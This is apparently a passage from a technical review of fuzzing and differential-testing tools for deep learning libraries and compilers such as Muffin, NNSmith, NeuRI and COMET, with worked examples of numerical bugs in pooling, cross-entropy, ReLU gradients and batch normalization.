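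Rounding alone can cause this. Between 128 and 256, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so even the smallest possible difference between two outputs near 200 exceeds ε. Muffin is therefore more likely to miss bugs in models whose layers produce large numbers. The condition also applies to the final outputs, so a small difference there prevents any check of the loss function.

Gu and colleagues chose t by trying values from 0.001 to 0.4. The number of inconsistencies fell slowly as t rose, then levelled off once t reached 0.15. They accept that this threshold can miss a bug with a small effect, but argue that another input or model could enlarge the effect enough to reveal it.

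### What Muffin found in three libraries

Gu and colleagues generated 300 models, 50 for each of six datasets. Four of the datasets contain images, and the other two contain sequences (a sine wave and stock prices). They tested 15 library versions in five groups, each with one version of TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK. The newest group, which they used to count bugs, contained TensorFlow 2.0.0, Theano 1.0.4 and CNTK 2.7.0.

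When one of three libraries disagrees with the other two, it is probably the one with the bug. Two of the researchers checked each report against the libraries' source code, and a third joined them if the libraries seemed to be based on different ideas. They counted a crash or a NaN only if at least one library ran the same model properly. Comparing libraries therefore helped even with failures visible in a single library, because a successful run in another library suggests that the model is valid.

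The researchers found 39 new bugs:

| Library | Forward | Loss | Backward | NaN | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Theano | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| CNTK | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | **12** | **2** | **3** | **1** | **21** | **39** |

The TensorFlow row includes only bugs that were still present in version 2.6.0. Muffin also found a bug in 2.0.0 that the developers had since fixed. In that bug, a global max-pooling layer returned minus infinity when its inputs were NaN, which could hide a failure in an earlier calculation.

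Theano and CNTK account for 35 of the 39 bugs, and more than half of the 39 are crashes. Only five bugs arose in the loss or backward calculation, so finding most of the bugs did not require comparing those stages. The comparison mattered more for TensorFlow. All three of its bugs that produced wrong numbers were in the loss or gradients, so a tool that compared only forward outputs would have missed them.

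### Average pooling and cross-entropy

One of the forward bugs was in average pooling on Theano, where CRADLE had already found a different error. The new bug appeared when the patch was as large as the whole input and the padding option was "same", which pads the edges when necessary to keep the output at a standard size. Theano then averaged the wrong part of the array, and its result differed from the other libraries' by more than 13.

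A misplaced patch can greatly change the result of average pooling. For example, the mean of a 2 × 2 image with the values 2, 10, 20 and 40 is 18, but a patch that starts one row and one column too early covers only the 2 and three padding zeros. According to its documentation, Theano lets the caller include padding in the average or leave it out, so the result would be 0.5 or 2, respectively. The bug depends on the layer's settings and the size of its input, so a test of one pooling layer with the same settings and size should also expose it.

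Binary cross-entropy, a loss function for yes-or-no classifiers, caused one of TensorFlow's two loss bugs. For a prediction p between 0 and 1 and a label y of 0 or 1, the loss is

−(y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)).

If the label is 0 and the model predicts 1, the formula contains ln 0 and the loss is infinite. Libraries avoid this by limiting predictions to a range such as 0.0000001 to 0.9999999. In float32, the number closest to 0.9999999 is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ below 1. The loss is then −ln(1.19 × 10⁻⁷), or 15.94, the value Theano and CNTK returned.

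TensorFlow returned 15.33 because it limited the prediction and then added another 10⁻⁷ inside the logarithm, giving −ln(2.19 × 10⁻⁷). The gap of 0.61 is about four times Muffin's threshold. (The paper's printed example appears to swap the labels and predictions, since its results match only if the zeros and ones are the labels.)

TensorFlow's developers confirmed this as a bug, although the library's documentation had described the same behaviour. The version 2.0 page for *tf.keras.metrics.BinaryCrossentropy* describes both adjustments for the corresponding metric and gives a result of 15.33 for a prediction of 1 and a label of 0. The mathematical answer is infinity, so any finite result is a substitute. But the second adjustment is redundant and makes the result less accurate when the prediction is already within the permitted range.

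The loss can also depend on whether the loss function runs alone or as part of a model. In the forum thread *Model.evaluate() not returning expected loss in certain contexts*, a user described a Keras model that predicted 1 when the label was 0. Calling the loss function directly gave 15.33, but evaluating the whole model gave 909.5. When the user made the inputs ten times larger, the direct call still gave 15.33, but the model's loss rose to 9,095.

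The model's last step was a sigmoid, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. For a large positive score and a label of 0, the exact loss is almost equal to the score. The tenfold rise therefore suggests that Keras calculated the loss from the score before the sigmoid, where no limit was necessary. If so, evaluating the whole model ran code that a test of the loss function alone would not have run.

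### The gradient of ReLU at zero

The backward bugs included the disagreement in the two-layer example, which Gu and colleagues traced to a comparison operator. Theano passed the gradient back when the input to ReLU was greater than or equal to zero, while TensorFlow and CNTK did so only when it was greater than zero. The forward outputs are identical, so only comparing gradients can reveal the difference.

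It is less clear whether Theano was wrong. Any slope from 0 to 1 is mathematically legitimate at the corner, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. TensorFlow and PyTorch use 0, and the documentation of JAX, another numerical library, also specifies 0. PyTorch's gradient check cannot settle the question, because at zero it gives (h − 0) / 2h = 0.5, which matches neither choice.

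In theory, the slope used for ReLU at zero should almost never affect training, because an input to ReLU has essentially no chance of being exactly zero if the starting weights are random. Bertoin and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a digit classifier in float32 with the same starting weights and the same batches. One copy used a slope of 0 and the other used 1. Their weights were identical until step 65, when an input to ReLU was exactly zero, and then they diverged. A repeat run with a slope of 0 matched the first exactly, so other randomness did not cause the divergence.

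Limited precision makes exact zeros much more common. Bertoin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and checked whether the choice of slope at zero changed any gradient across the dataset. It did for 40% of the sets in float32, all of them in a 16-bit format and none in double precision. A unit test that runs only in double precision, as PyTorch's gradient check normally does, is therefore unlikely to produce such a zero by chance, though a developer who knew about the problem could test an input of zero.

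In longer training runs, accuracy tended to fall as the chosen slope moved further from 0, and some models failed to learn at all. Batch normalization greatly reduced the effect. The difference Muffin found can therefore matter in practice, even though Theano's choice broke no mathematical rule. Gu and colleagues attribute some of the other bugs they found to unclear specifications, including the treatment of ties in max pooling.

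### Coverage and false alarms

Gu and colleagues measured function coverage as the share of 59 functions they considered relevant to learning that each tool called. Muffin called 58 (98.3%) and LEMON called 21 (35.6%). LEMON started from 11 existing models and missed several kinds of convolution that those models did not use. It also missed various loss functions because it does not train its models, so part of the gap exists because Muffin tests training, rather than because it generates new models.

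Line coverage was much lower, at 43.2% for Muffin and 20.9% for LEMON. A function counts as covered after a single call, even if the call uses only one of its settings and skips most of its code. Muffin could therefore reach near-perfect function coverage while leaving more than half of the measured lines untested.

With 300 models each on the newest library versions, Muffin found 45 inconsistencies in the forward calculation and LEMON found seven. The totals combine results from three pairs of libraries, so a fault in one library can count twice. LEMON flagged four layers, all of which were also flagged by Muffin and by a variant of Muffin that runs one layer at a time. Muffin usually took longer than LEMON, except on ImageNet, where LEMON's starting models are large. There, Muffin took 28 to 49 minutes for 50 models, depending on the library versions, and LEMON took at least 80 minutes.

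Gu and colleagues counted few false alarms, one among 19 distinct inconsistencies and four among 25 distinct crashes. The false crashes came from models that a library did not support, a problem that affected 77 of 900 runs. These crashes produced clear error messages, so a program could filter them out.

The false inconsistency came from a loss function that expresses the average error as a percentage. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the function's multiplication by 100, but this alone would raise a difference of 0.00001 to only 0.001, well below the threshold. The function also divides each error by the correct value, so a correct value close to zero probably caused the rest of the increase.

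*Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* reports a much less favourable result from an independent rerun of Muffin, in which up to 58% of the flagged bugs were false alarms. The rerun used Theano and an older version of TensorFlow (1.14), and it tested different models, with text as well as image data. The study attributes most of the false alarms to differences in how libraries set the starting weights, arrange data or interpret a layer's settings.

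The two studies also seem to differ in what they count as a bug. The rerun treated any deliberate difference in implementation as a false alarm, whereas Gu and colleagues counted some differences as bugs even where the specification was unclear. By the rerun's stricter standard, Theano's gradient for ReLU at zero might not count as a bug.

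## Generators that solve for valid and varied models

LEMON avoids invalid models by adding only layers that preserve the shape of the data, and Muffin does so by inserting reshaping layers. Later generators compute which shapes and settings are compatible, so they can connect a wider range of operators directly. Several of them test compilers rather than ordinary libraries.

### Why most random combinations fail

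Matrix multiplication pairs each row of one array with each column of another, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products, so the rows of the first array must be as long as the columns of the second. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated model that multiplies two 2 × 10 arrays. PyTorch reports an error because the rows of the first contain ten numbers and the columns of the second contain two. The model then adds the second array to the product, so their shapes must also be compatible. Changing the first array to 2 × 2 satisfies both conditions, because the product is then 2 × 10, like the second array.

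Random sizes rarely meet even these two conditions. If every dimension is a random whole number from 1 to 10, the multiplication works 10% of the time. The addition then works 28% of the time, including cases where the library stretches a dimension of size 1 to match the other, so only 2.8% of the models run. Language models do better than chance but still make such mistakes. Yang and colleagues checked 610 tests from WhiteFox, which uses a language model to write test programs, and found 290 invalid.

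Reshaping prevents these errors but can hide bugs. *NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that adds the output of a convolution, with shape 1 × 2 × 1 × 48, to an array of shape 1 × 1 × 48. The model crashed TVM, a deep learning compiler. The crash disappeared when the second array was slightly too long and the model trimmed it to fit, and also when every dimension of the second array was 1.

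### NNSmith's rules and solver

NNSmith tests three compilers: TVM, Microsoft's ONNXRuntime and Nvidia's TensorRT. It runs each generated model in PyTorch without compiling it, then compares the output with that of the compiled model. If the outputs differ, it compiles the model again with optimizations turned off. If the optimized and unoptimized outputs differ, the fault is probably in the optimizations.

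Each operator has a handwritten rule that gives the conditions on its inputs and settings and a formula for the shape of its output. For a pooling layer with patch width k, stride s and padding p on each side, applied to an array of width w, the conditions are

k ≥ 1, s ≥ 1, p ≥ 0 and k ≤ w + 2p,

and the output width is

⌊(w + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The same formulas apply to the height. Most rules are short, and 59 of the 73 take no more than four lines of code.

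NNSmith builds a model one operator at a time. It picks an operator at random, adds its conditions to those already in the model, and passes them all to Z3, a program that searches for numbers that satisfy every condition. If Z3 finds a solution, NNSmith keeps the operator.

For example, suppose a 7 × 7 image goes through a pooling layer with square patches and no padding, and NNSmith wants to multiply the result by a 3 × 5 array. The pooled image must have three columns, so

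⌊(7 − k) / s⌋ + 1 = 3.

There are four solutions:

| Patch width k | Stride s | Output width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ⌊6/3⌋ + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 2 | ⌊5/2⌋ + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 | ⌊4/2⌋ + 1 = 3 |
| 5 | 1 | ⌊2/1⌋ + 1 = 3 |

If the other array had eight rows, there would be no solution, because pooling without padding cannot enlarge the image. NNSmith would then have to try something else.

Z3 tends to return extreme values. For a dimension that only had to be at least 1, it always returned 1. After completing a model, NNSmith therefore assigns each size and setting a random range within one of the intervals 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on, and adds these ranges as extra conditions. In the example, a range of 4–7 for k leaves only the last solution, and a range of 6–7 leaves none. When no solution remains, NNSmith drops a random half of the extra conditions and tries again. In a four-hour run, this method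 roughly doubled the number of distinct combinations of operator, input type and settings.

### Inputs that avoid NaN and infinity

A model that runs may still be useless for comparing implementations if it produces NaN or infinity, because two correct implementations can handle these values differently, and a later operator can turn them back into ordinary-looking numbers. With PyTorch's default starting weights, 56.8% of NNSmith's 20-operator models produced NaN or infinity somewhere.

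NNSmith searches for weights and inputs that produce no NaN or infinity anywhere in the model. It finds the first operator that returns one of these values and computes a loss that measures how far the operator's input is outside the permitted range. For the square root of z, the loss is max(−z, 0). NNSmith then adjusts the weights and inputs in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model multiplies its input x = 3 by the weight w = −1 and takes the square root of the product z. Then z = −3 and the loss is 3. The gradient of the loss is −3 for w and 1 for x. Subtracting half of each gradient gives w = 0.5 and x = 2.5, so z becomes 1.25 and has a real square root. ReLU would stall this search because its gradient is zero for negative inputs, so NNSmith uses a small positive slope there instead.

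For 10-operator models, the search succeeded 98% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 83 milliseconds to generate a model.

### What NNSmith found

Liu and colleagues compared NNSmith with LEMON and GraphFuzzer in four-hour runs. GraphFuzzer is an earlier tool that trims or pads arrays to make them fit. Its code was not public, so they reimplemented it. They measured branch coverage, the share of the code's alternative paths that the tests took. NNSmith covered 1.8 times as many branches as GraphFuzzer in ONNXRuntime, but only 1.08 times as many in TVM. ONNXRuntime has many optimizations for specific combinations of operators, while TVM's are more general, so a greater variety of combinations helps less in TVM.

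The difference in crashes was larger. NNSmith triggered 38 distinct crashes in ONNXRuntime and 13 in TVM, while GraphFuzzer triggered one in each and LEMON none. Over seven months, NNSmith found 72 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 58 and fixed 51. Only 17 of the bugs produced wrong results, and the rest caused crashes. Ten of the 72 were in the PyTorch code that exports models for the compilers.

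### Rules inferred from recorded calls

Writing rules by hand limits variety. NNSmith supported only about 60 operators after its first year, while PyTorch has more than 2,000 functions. *NeuRI* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) infers the rules automatically instead. It runs the test suites of PyTorch and TensorFlow and records the settings, input shapes and output shapes of successful calls. It then alters the recorded calls, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two numbers, and records which new calls work.

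NeuRI tries formulas with up to five arithmetic operations, starting with the shortest, until one fits all the successful calls. Pooling with a stride of 1 and no padding shows how further records narrow the choice:

| Input width w | Patch width k | Output width | Formulas that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | k, w − 1, w − k + 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | w − 1, w − k + 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | w − k + 1 |

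Failed calls help establish the conditions. If a patch of width 5 fails on an array of width 4, the inferred conditions must exclude that call.

NeuRI inferred rules for 620 of the 681 PyTorch functions it tried. Where it has no rule, it can reuse a recorded call exactly if the model already contains arrays of the right shape. Some inferred rules are wrong. For three-dimensional average pooling, NeuRI learned the output height ⌊h/k⌋ + min(1, p) instead of ⌊(h + 2p)/k⌋. With p = 1, both formulas give 5 when h = 8 and k = 2, but when h = 9 and k = 3, the learned formula gives 4 and the correct one gives 3. Such errors did little harm, since 98.9% of the PyTorch models were valid and NeuRI discards any model that fails without compilation.

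NeuRI runs each model with and without the library's compiler and compares the results. In four hours it covered 15% more branches than NNSmith in PyTorch and 24% more in TensorFlow. Its lead over DeepREL, a tool that tests individual functions, was only 2% in PyTorch and 7% in TensorFlow. On TensorFlow, NeuRI made 108,572 valid models in the time Muffin took to make 302.

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the models. Single-operator models covered less of PyTorch's code than larger ones, but going from five operators to 13 changed coverage by only about 0.1%. For compilers, connecting a few operators seems to matter more than building a large model. With a default of five operators, NeuRI found 100 new bugs in four months, and developers confirmed 81 of them.

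### Covering more layer pairs and settings

Practical models contain few combinations of layers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *COMET*, counted only 25 distinct pairs of connected layers in ten published models with 2,025 layers in total. Their tool builds smaller versions of such models, removing repetition while keeping the variety. It cut one image classifier from 782 layers to 41, which reduced the time to load and run it from 65 seconds to six.

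COMET then alters the small models to produce combinations it has not yet tested. It tracks three kinds of coverage for the 59 types of layer in Keras:

- **Inputs:** the number types, numbers of dimensions and shapes that each type of layer has received.
- **Settings:** the values that each setting has taken.
- **Pairs:** the share of 2,170 possible pairs in which one layer has fed directly into another. COMET excludes pairs that cannot work, such as a three-dimensional convolution followed by a two-dimensional one.

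COMET has eight mutation rules and favours those that have often produced a new combination or reached a new branch in the library. It compares several libraries, using conversion programs to translate each Keras model for PyTorch, MXNet and ONNXRuntime.

Li and colleagues compared COMET with three earlier tools on TensorFlow. Each generator ran for six hours, and CRADLE used the ten published models unchanged.

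| Share covered | COMET | Muffin | LEMON | CRADLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 69.7% | 34.1% | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Settings | 50.2% | 25.9% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Pairs | 39.0% | 15.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Branches | 19.4% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

The first three measures favour COMET because its search tries to increase them. Branch coverage is a somewhat fairer measure, although COMET's search also uses it as a guide. COMET's branch coverage was only 3.4 percentage points higher than Muffin's, even though COMET covered two and a half times as many pairs. The comparison also left out Muffin's tests of training, and leaving them out may have lowered Muffin's coverage.

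COMET found 32 new bugs: 23 crashes, eight NaN bugs and only one inconsistency. Developers confirmed 21 of the 32. The inconsistency came from an unusual setting of one softmax layer, so a single-layer test with that setting might have found it.

### Language models that write the tests

Another way to get a valid model is to start from a program that already works. *MoCo* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2024) removes the middle layers from such a program and inserts altered versions one at a time. It checks each program without comparing libraries, and reports a possible bug if the program fails when the inserted code should work or runs when the code should fail. It found 64 bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Jittor, and developers confirmed 51.

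Yang and colleagues' tool, FUEL, uses one language model to write test programs and another to analyse the results. After each test, the second model receives the newly covered code, a report of a possible bug, or the error message from an invalid test. It summarizes this feedback and suggests what to try next. A separate search picks operators for the next test, favouring those that have appeared rarely, caused few errors or reached new code. Without this search, the language model tends to choose common operators such as convolutions.

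The feedback also lets FUEL repair invalid models. In a run of 1,000 tests, 228 models were invalid and FUEL repaired 121 of them, two of which then exposed new bugs. Like NeuRI, FUEL compares each model's results with and without compilation. Yang and colleagues ran it for 24 hours against four other tools, all with the same method of comparison. The results for PyTorch were:

| Tool | Tests | Lines covered | Bugs found |
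|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | 3,587 | 97,195 | 8 |
| NeuRI | 632,310 | 92,274 | 2 |
| WhiteFox | 7,651 | 88,390 | 1 |
| NNSmith | 103,248 | 87,922 | 1 |
| TitanFuzz | 40,721 | 98,487 | 0 |

TitanFuzz, which tests individual functions, covered the most code but found no bugs. This suggests that running a line of code does not reveal a bug that appears only in a certain combination of functions. However, the older tools were at a disadvantage because developers had already fixed many of the bugs those tools could find. The bug counts are also small. On TensorFlow, FUEL found two bugs and the others found none.

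In runs of 1,000 tests, FUEL found six bugs for $1.68 with its default pair of language models, and eight for $9.63 with a stronger pair, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Across all its runs, it found 104 possible bugs, of which developers confirmed 93 and fixed 53. They rejected five because the numerical differences were too small.

### Guidance by several measurements

Generators that look for large disagreements or new combinations can produce models that take a long time to run. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) split the models from earlier generators into a faster half and a slower half. COMET's faster models took 994 seconds of running time per bug, and its slower models took 1,195. For another generator, Gandalf, the figures were 110 and 794 seconds.

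The tool DLMMM scores each model on how much disagreement it causes between libraries, how many distinct small combinations of operators it contains, and how fast it runs. It gives more weight to a measurement that varies widely between models and is not closely correlated with the other two. DLMMM then mutates high-scoring models and favours operators that have raised the score. Its models took 3.5 seconds to run on average, compared with 14.5 seconds for Muffin's and 122.7 seconds for COMET's.

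DLMMM compares TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore. Zou and colleagues tested it for six hours on each of seven sources of input data. They reported 19 distinct crashes, compared with 13 for COMET, 11 for Gandalf, one for LEMON and none for Muffin. Developers confirmed 16 of DLMMM's crashes, but 11 of the 19 were memory allocation failures in MindSpore.

Zou and colleagues also counted 175 "NaN & inconsistency bugs", but this is a poor estimate of the number of faults. They removed duplicates by comparing the models' structures, so they could have counted one fault many times. They attribute many of the reports to accumulated rounding errors or the randomness of dropout.

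No version of DLMMM that used only one measurement found more than five crashes or eight numerical disagreements, while the full version found 19 and 175. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of combining measurements, because the full version's totals cover all seven sources of data and the simpler versions seem to have used only random inputs. On random inputs alone, the full version still found many more problems than the simpler versions, with 13 crashes and 39 numerical disagreements.

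### Bugs that need several operators together

The best evidence from these tools for testing connected operators is the number of bugs that no operator triggers alone. Three of the studies give counts:

| Tool | What it compares | Bugs counted | Share needing several operators or layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | Compiled models with PyTorch | 43 in compilers' transformations | 86% |
| NeuRI | PyTorch with and without compilation | 62 from generated models | 63% |
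| NeuRI | TensorFlow with and without compilation | Up to 15 | 36% |
| COMET | Several libraries | 21 confirmed | 29% |

One bug that NeuRI found took only two operators to trigger. The model stacked three ones into an array and took the reciprocal of each, so the result should have been three ones. After compilation, the third number was unpredictable because the generated code mixed up the input's memory with the output's.

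NNSmith found a similar problem in ONNXRuntime, which simplifies the product of two scaled matrices, (a × A)(b × B), to (a × b)(AB). If B is a 1 × 1 matrix, ONNXRuntime can treat it as an ordinary number, rearrange the product incorrectly and crash. A test of matrix multiplication alone would not trigger the simplification.

The highest percentage, NNSmith's 86%, covers only bugs in the stage where a compiler rewrites a model, and amounts to about 37 of its 72 bugs. It is also partly true by definition, because when Liu, Lin and colleagues could not inspect the code, they assigned a bug to this stage if its operators did not trigger it separately. NeuRI's figure for TensorFlow rests on few bugs because the researchers stopped reporting them after the first 15, none of which the developers had fixed within a month.

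The contrast between NeuRI and COMET probably reflects what they test. A compiler often merges neighbouring operators into one piece of code, which creates bugs that cannot occur when each operator runs separately. COMET mostly tests ordinary libraries and the programs that convert models between them. Three of its six bugs that needed a particular sequence of layers were in the converters, which leaves three in the libraries themselves. (The paper's text describes a seventh, in ONNXRuntime, that its table attributes only to an unusual input.)

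Even in compilers, single operators can cause many of the wrong results. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models return wrong outputs without an error. About 38% arose when the compiler translated or optimized operators, and were usually triggered by extreme values or by one operator with unusual settings or inputs. Another 34% involved memory, typically when one operation overwrote an array that shared its memory with another array, or when a sequence of operators changed how the data was laid out.

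Li and colleagues also ran five leading compiler-testing tools on a benchmark of such bugs. Together, the tools detected only 33.8% of the bugs and missed every one in the stage that turns a user's program into a graph, often because ordinary Python code in the model, rather than a numerical operator, triggered the bug. Li and colleagues then built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to add known trigger patterns to existing tests. It found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

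## Why a layer inside a model meets different inputs, and the experiment that tested it

A bug that one layer can trigger alone may still be easier to find by testing a whole model. Li and colleagues report that most of COMET's confirmed bugs needed no particular sequence of layers, only an unusual input or setting, or a NaN. Earlier layers in a model determine the inputs of later ones, so a model can give a layer unusual inputs that a tester would not think to try. Gu and colleagues explain Muffin's results this way, and they also ran a version of Muffin that tests one layer at a time.

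### How earlier layers change the inputs

Most bugs in a layer affect only some inputs. If a random test triggers a certain bug with probability p, the probability of triggering it at least once in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the bug, 10,000 tests have a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. If each test has a one-in-four chance, ten tests have a 94% chance. A tester can therefore improve the odds by running more tests or by choosing inputs that are more likely to trigger the bug.

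A layer may accept an array of thousands of numbers, each with almost any value. Gu and colleagues argue that random sampling from such a large range rarely produces the special cases that trigger some bugs. Inside a model the range is much narrower. ReLU never outputs a negative number, a sigmoid outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, and the outputs of softmax add up to 1. So the next layer receives numbers with a distinctive pattern, such as an array full of zeros. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that code written to test one function or a pair of functions lacks the context in which programs normally call them.

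The narrower range can also hide bugs. A naive softmax returns NaN for a score of 89, but a sigmoid directly before it will never produce such a score. A bug that affects only negative inputs will not show up in a layer directly after ReLU. Muffin reduces this problem by placing the same type of layer after many different ones.

### Ties in max pooling

Gu and colleagues illustrate the argument with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window of its input. For a window with the values 2 and 5, the output is 5. A small change to the 5 changes the output by the same amount, and a small change to the 2 has no effect, so the gradient is (0, 1).

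If the two values are equal, the libraries produce identical forward outputs but different gradients. TensorFlow and CNTK pass the gradient back to one of the tied values, while Theano passes it to all of them. If the next layer sends back a gradient of 1, TensorFlow and CNTK return, say, (1, 0) and Theano returns (1, 1).

Random inputs almost never contain ties. If a generator picks numbers from 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) equally spaced values between 0 and 1, the two values in a window have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching. A test with 10,000 windows therefore has a 0.06% chance of including a tie.

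Putting ReLU before the pooling layer makes ties common. Suppose the inputs to ReLU are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so both values in a window are zero with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Larger windows tie less often, but a pooling layer usually has many windows:

| Values in each window | Probability that all are zero | Chance of at least one such window in 10 | In 1,000 |
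|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 48% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 | 1/512 | 2% | 86% |

Neighbouring inputs are often similar because a convolution calculates them from overlapping parts of an image, and this similarity makes ties more likely. If two normally distributed inputs have a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are negative is a third, compared with a quarter if they were independent.

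These ties at zero are usually harmless, though. Suppose the inputs to ReLU are −1 and −3, so the pooling layer receives two zeros. In the backward calculation, each library multiplies the gradient from the pooling layer by the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative inputs:

| Stage of the backward calculation | TensorFlow and CNTK | Theano |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient arriving at the pooling layer | 1 | 1 |
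| Gradient after the pooling layer | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient after ReLU | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Muffin would flag the pooling layer because the gradients there differ by 1. But ReLU cancels the difference before it reaches any weights in earlier layers, so it does not affect training. The difference can get through if the inputs to ReLU are exactly zero, because Theano uses a slope of 1 at zero.

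### Ties that change the weights

Ties between positive values can affect training. Boustany (2024) points out in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* that images often contain areas of uniform brightness, such as flat surfaces, which produce identical values in a pooling window.

Suppose a convolution multiplies every pixel by a single weight, w = 2, and two neighbouring pixels both have the value 3. The pooling layer receives (6, 6) and outputs 6. To get the gradient for w, a library multiplies each pixel by the gradient for its position and adds up the results:

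- **TensorFlow and CNTK:** 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3
- **Theano:** 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6

The correct gradient is 3. Both numbers in the window always equal 3w, so the output is 3w, and increasing w by 0.001 increases the output by 0.003. Theano's rule gives 6, twice the correct value. In a 2 × 2 window with four tied values, it would give four times the correct value.

This is a stronger case for a bug than Theano's treatment of ReLU at zero, where any slope from 0 to 1 is legitimate. For a tied maximum, Boustany defines a legitimate gradient as one that gives a weight of 1 to one of the tied values or divides that weight among them. Both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are therefore acceptable, but (1, 1) is not, because its weights add up to 2.

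Gu and colleagues also found that TensorFlow handles ties inconsistently. For the general maximum function, it divides the gradient equally among the tied values, while Theano and CNTK do not. This difference caused another inconsistency, in the categorical hinge loss function.

### Why a gradient check fails at a tie

The usual gradient check cannot tell which of these rules are legitimate. Suppose both values in a window equal x, and the check nudges the first one. Raising it by h raises the maximum by h, but lowering it by h leaves the maximum unchanged because the other value is still x. The estimated slope is therefore

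((x + h) − x) / 2h = 0.5.

The same happens with the second value, so the check accepts only (0.5, 0.5). It rejects Theano's (1, 1), but it also rejects the legitimate (1, 0). PyTorch's fast mode has the same problem. If it nudges the two values by h·u₁ and h·u₂, the estimated slope is (u₁ + u₂) / 2, which again divides the gradient equally.

A developer who wants the check to pass on correct code therefore has a reason to avoid tied inputs, but then the test never covers how the code handles ties.

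One way to avoid this problem is to move both tied values by the same amount h, which changes the maximum by exactly h. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give this change, whereas (1, 1) gives 2h. In the small model with the shared weight, changing w moves both values together, so a gradient check on w would give 3 and show that Theano's answer of 6 is wrong. Connecting two layers reveals the error here without a second library, but a developer who already knew about ties could write an equivalent test for the pooling layer alone.

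Boustany measured how often the choice of rule changes the gradients of whole models in PyTorch. One version of each model gave the gradient to the first tied value, which Boustany describes as usual in deep learning libraries, and the other split it equally among the tied values. For a small digit classifier in float32, the gradients differed for all 1,000 random sets of weights. The difference was no larger than rounding error in 98.78% of cases, but much larger in the other 1.22%, typically around 0.001.

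VGG11, a larger image classifier, showed greater differences. In float32, the gradients differed by more than Boustany's threshold for rounding error in 47% of batches, compared with none in double precision.

The two rules led to similar accuracy after training. Training became unstable only with extreme versions of the rule, which Boustany considers impractical. These experiments did not include Theano's rule, so they do not show whether gradients several times too large would do more harm.

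Boustany also reports that Bertoin and colleagues published an erratum in 2023 to their study of ReLU's slope at zero, saying that the choice of slope affects training considerably less than they had originally stated. The evidence that choosing a different slope changes gradients is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces worse models.

### A misplaced constant in batch normalization

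The CNTK bug that CRADLE found in batch normalization depends on a different property of the input, namely how much its values vary. A batch normalization layer subtracts the mean from each value and divides by approximately the standard deviation. The formula in the documentation, Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, is

γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

where γ and β are adjustable numbers that start at 1 and 0. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all the values are the same. An older documentation page, Keras' *BatchNormalization*, gives its default value as 0.001.

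As Pham and colleagues show, the code for CNTK added ε after taking the square root instead of before. It therefore divided by √variance + ε. The effect depends on the variance:

| Variance | Correct divisor | CNTK's divisor | Correct output | CNTK's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0005 | 1.0010 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| 0.01 | 0.1049 | 0.1010 | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0332 | 0.0110 | 0.302 | 0.909 |

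The outputs are for a value one standard deviation above the mean, with γ = 1 and β = 0. At a variance of 1, the two divisors differ by 0.05%. At a variance of 0.0001, CNTK's divisor is a third of the correct one, so its output is three times the correct value.

At one particular variance the bug disappears completely. The two divisors are equal when

√variance = (1 − ε) / 2,

which for ε = 0.001 means a variance of about 0.2495. A test array in which half the values are 0 and half are 1 has a variance of 0.25, so it would hide the bug almost perfectly. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, and the divisors then differ by about 0.25%.

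Inside a model, the variance can become much smaller. If seven layers each halve the spread of the values, each divides the variance by four, and together they reduce it from 1 to about 0.00006. The input to a later batch normalization layer would then have a variance in the range where the bug has a large effect.

Trained models also differ from newly created layers in their stored variance. Batch normalization uses the variance of the current batch during training, but during prediction it uses a stored estimate, which Keras sets to 1 in a new layer. A simple prediction test of a new layer would therefore use a variance of 1 whatever its input, and the outputs would differ by only 0.05%. CRADLE's models came with estimates from earlier training. For one image classifier, the bug produced inconsistent results on 580 of 5,000 images.

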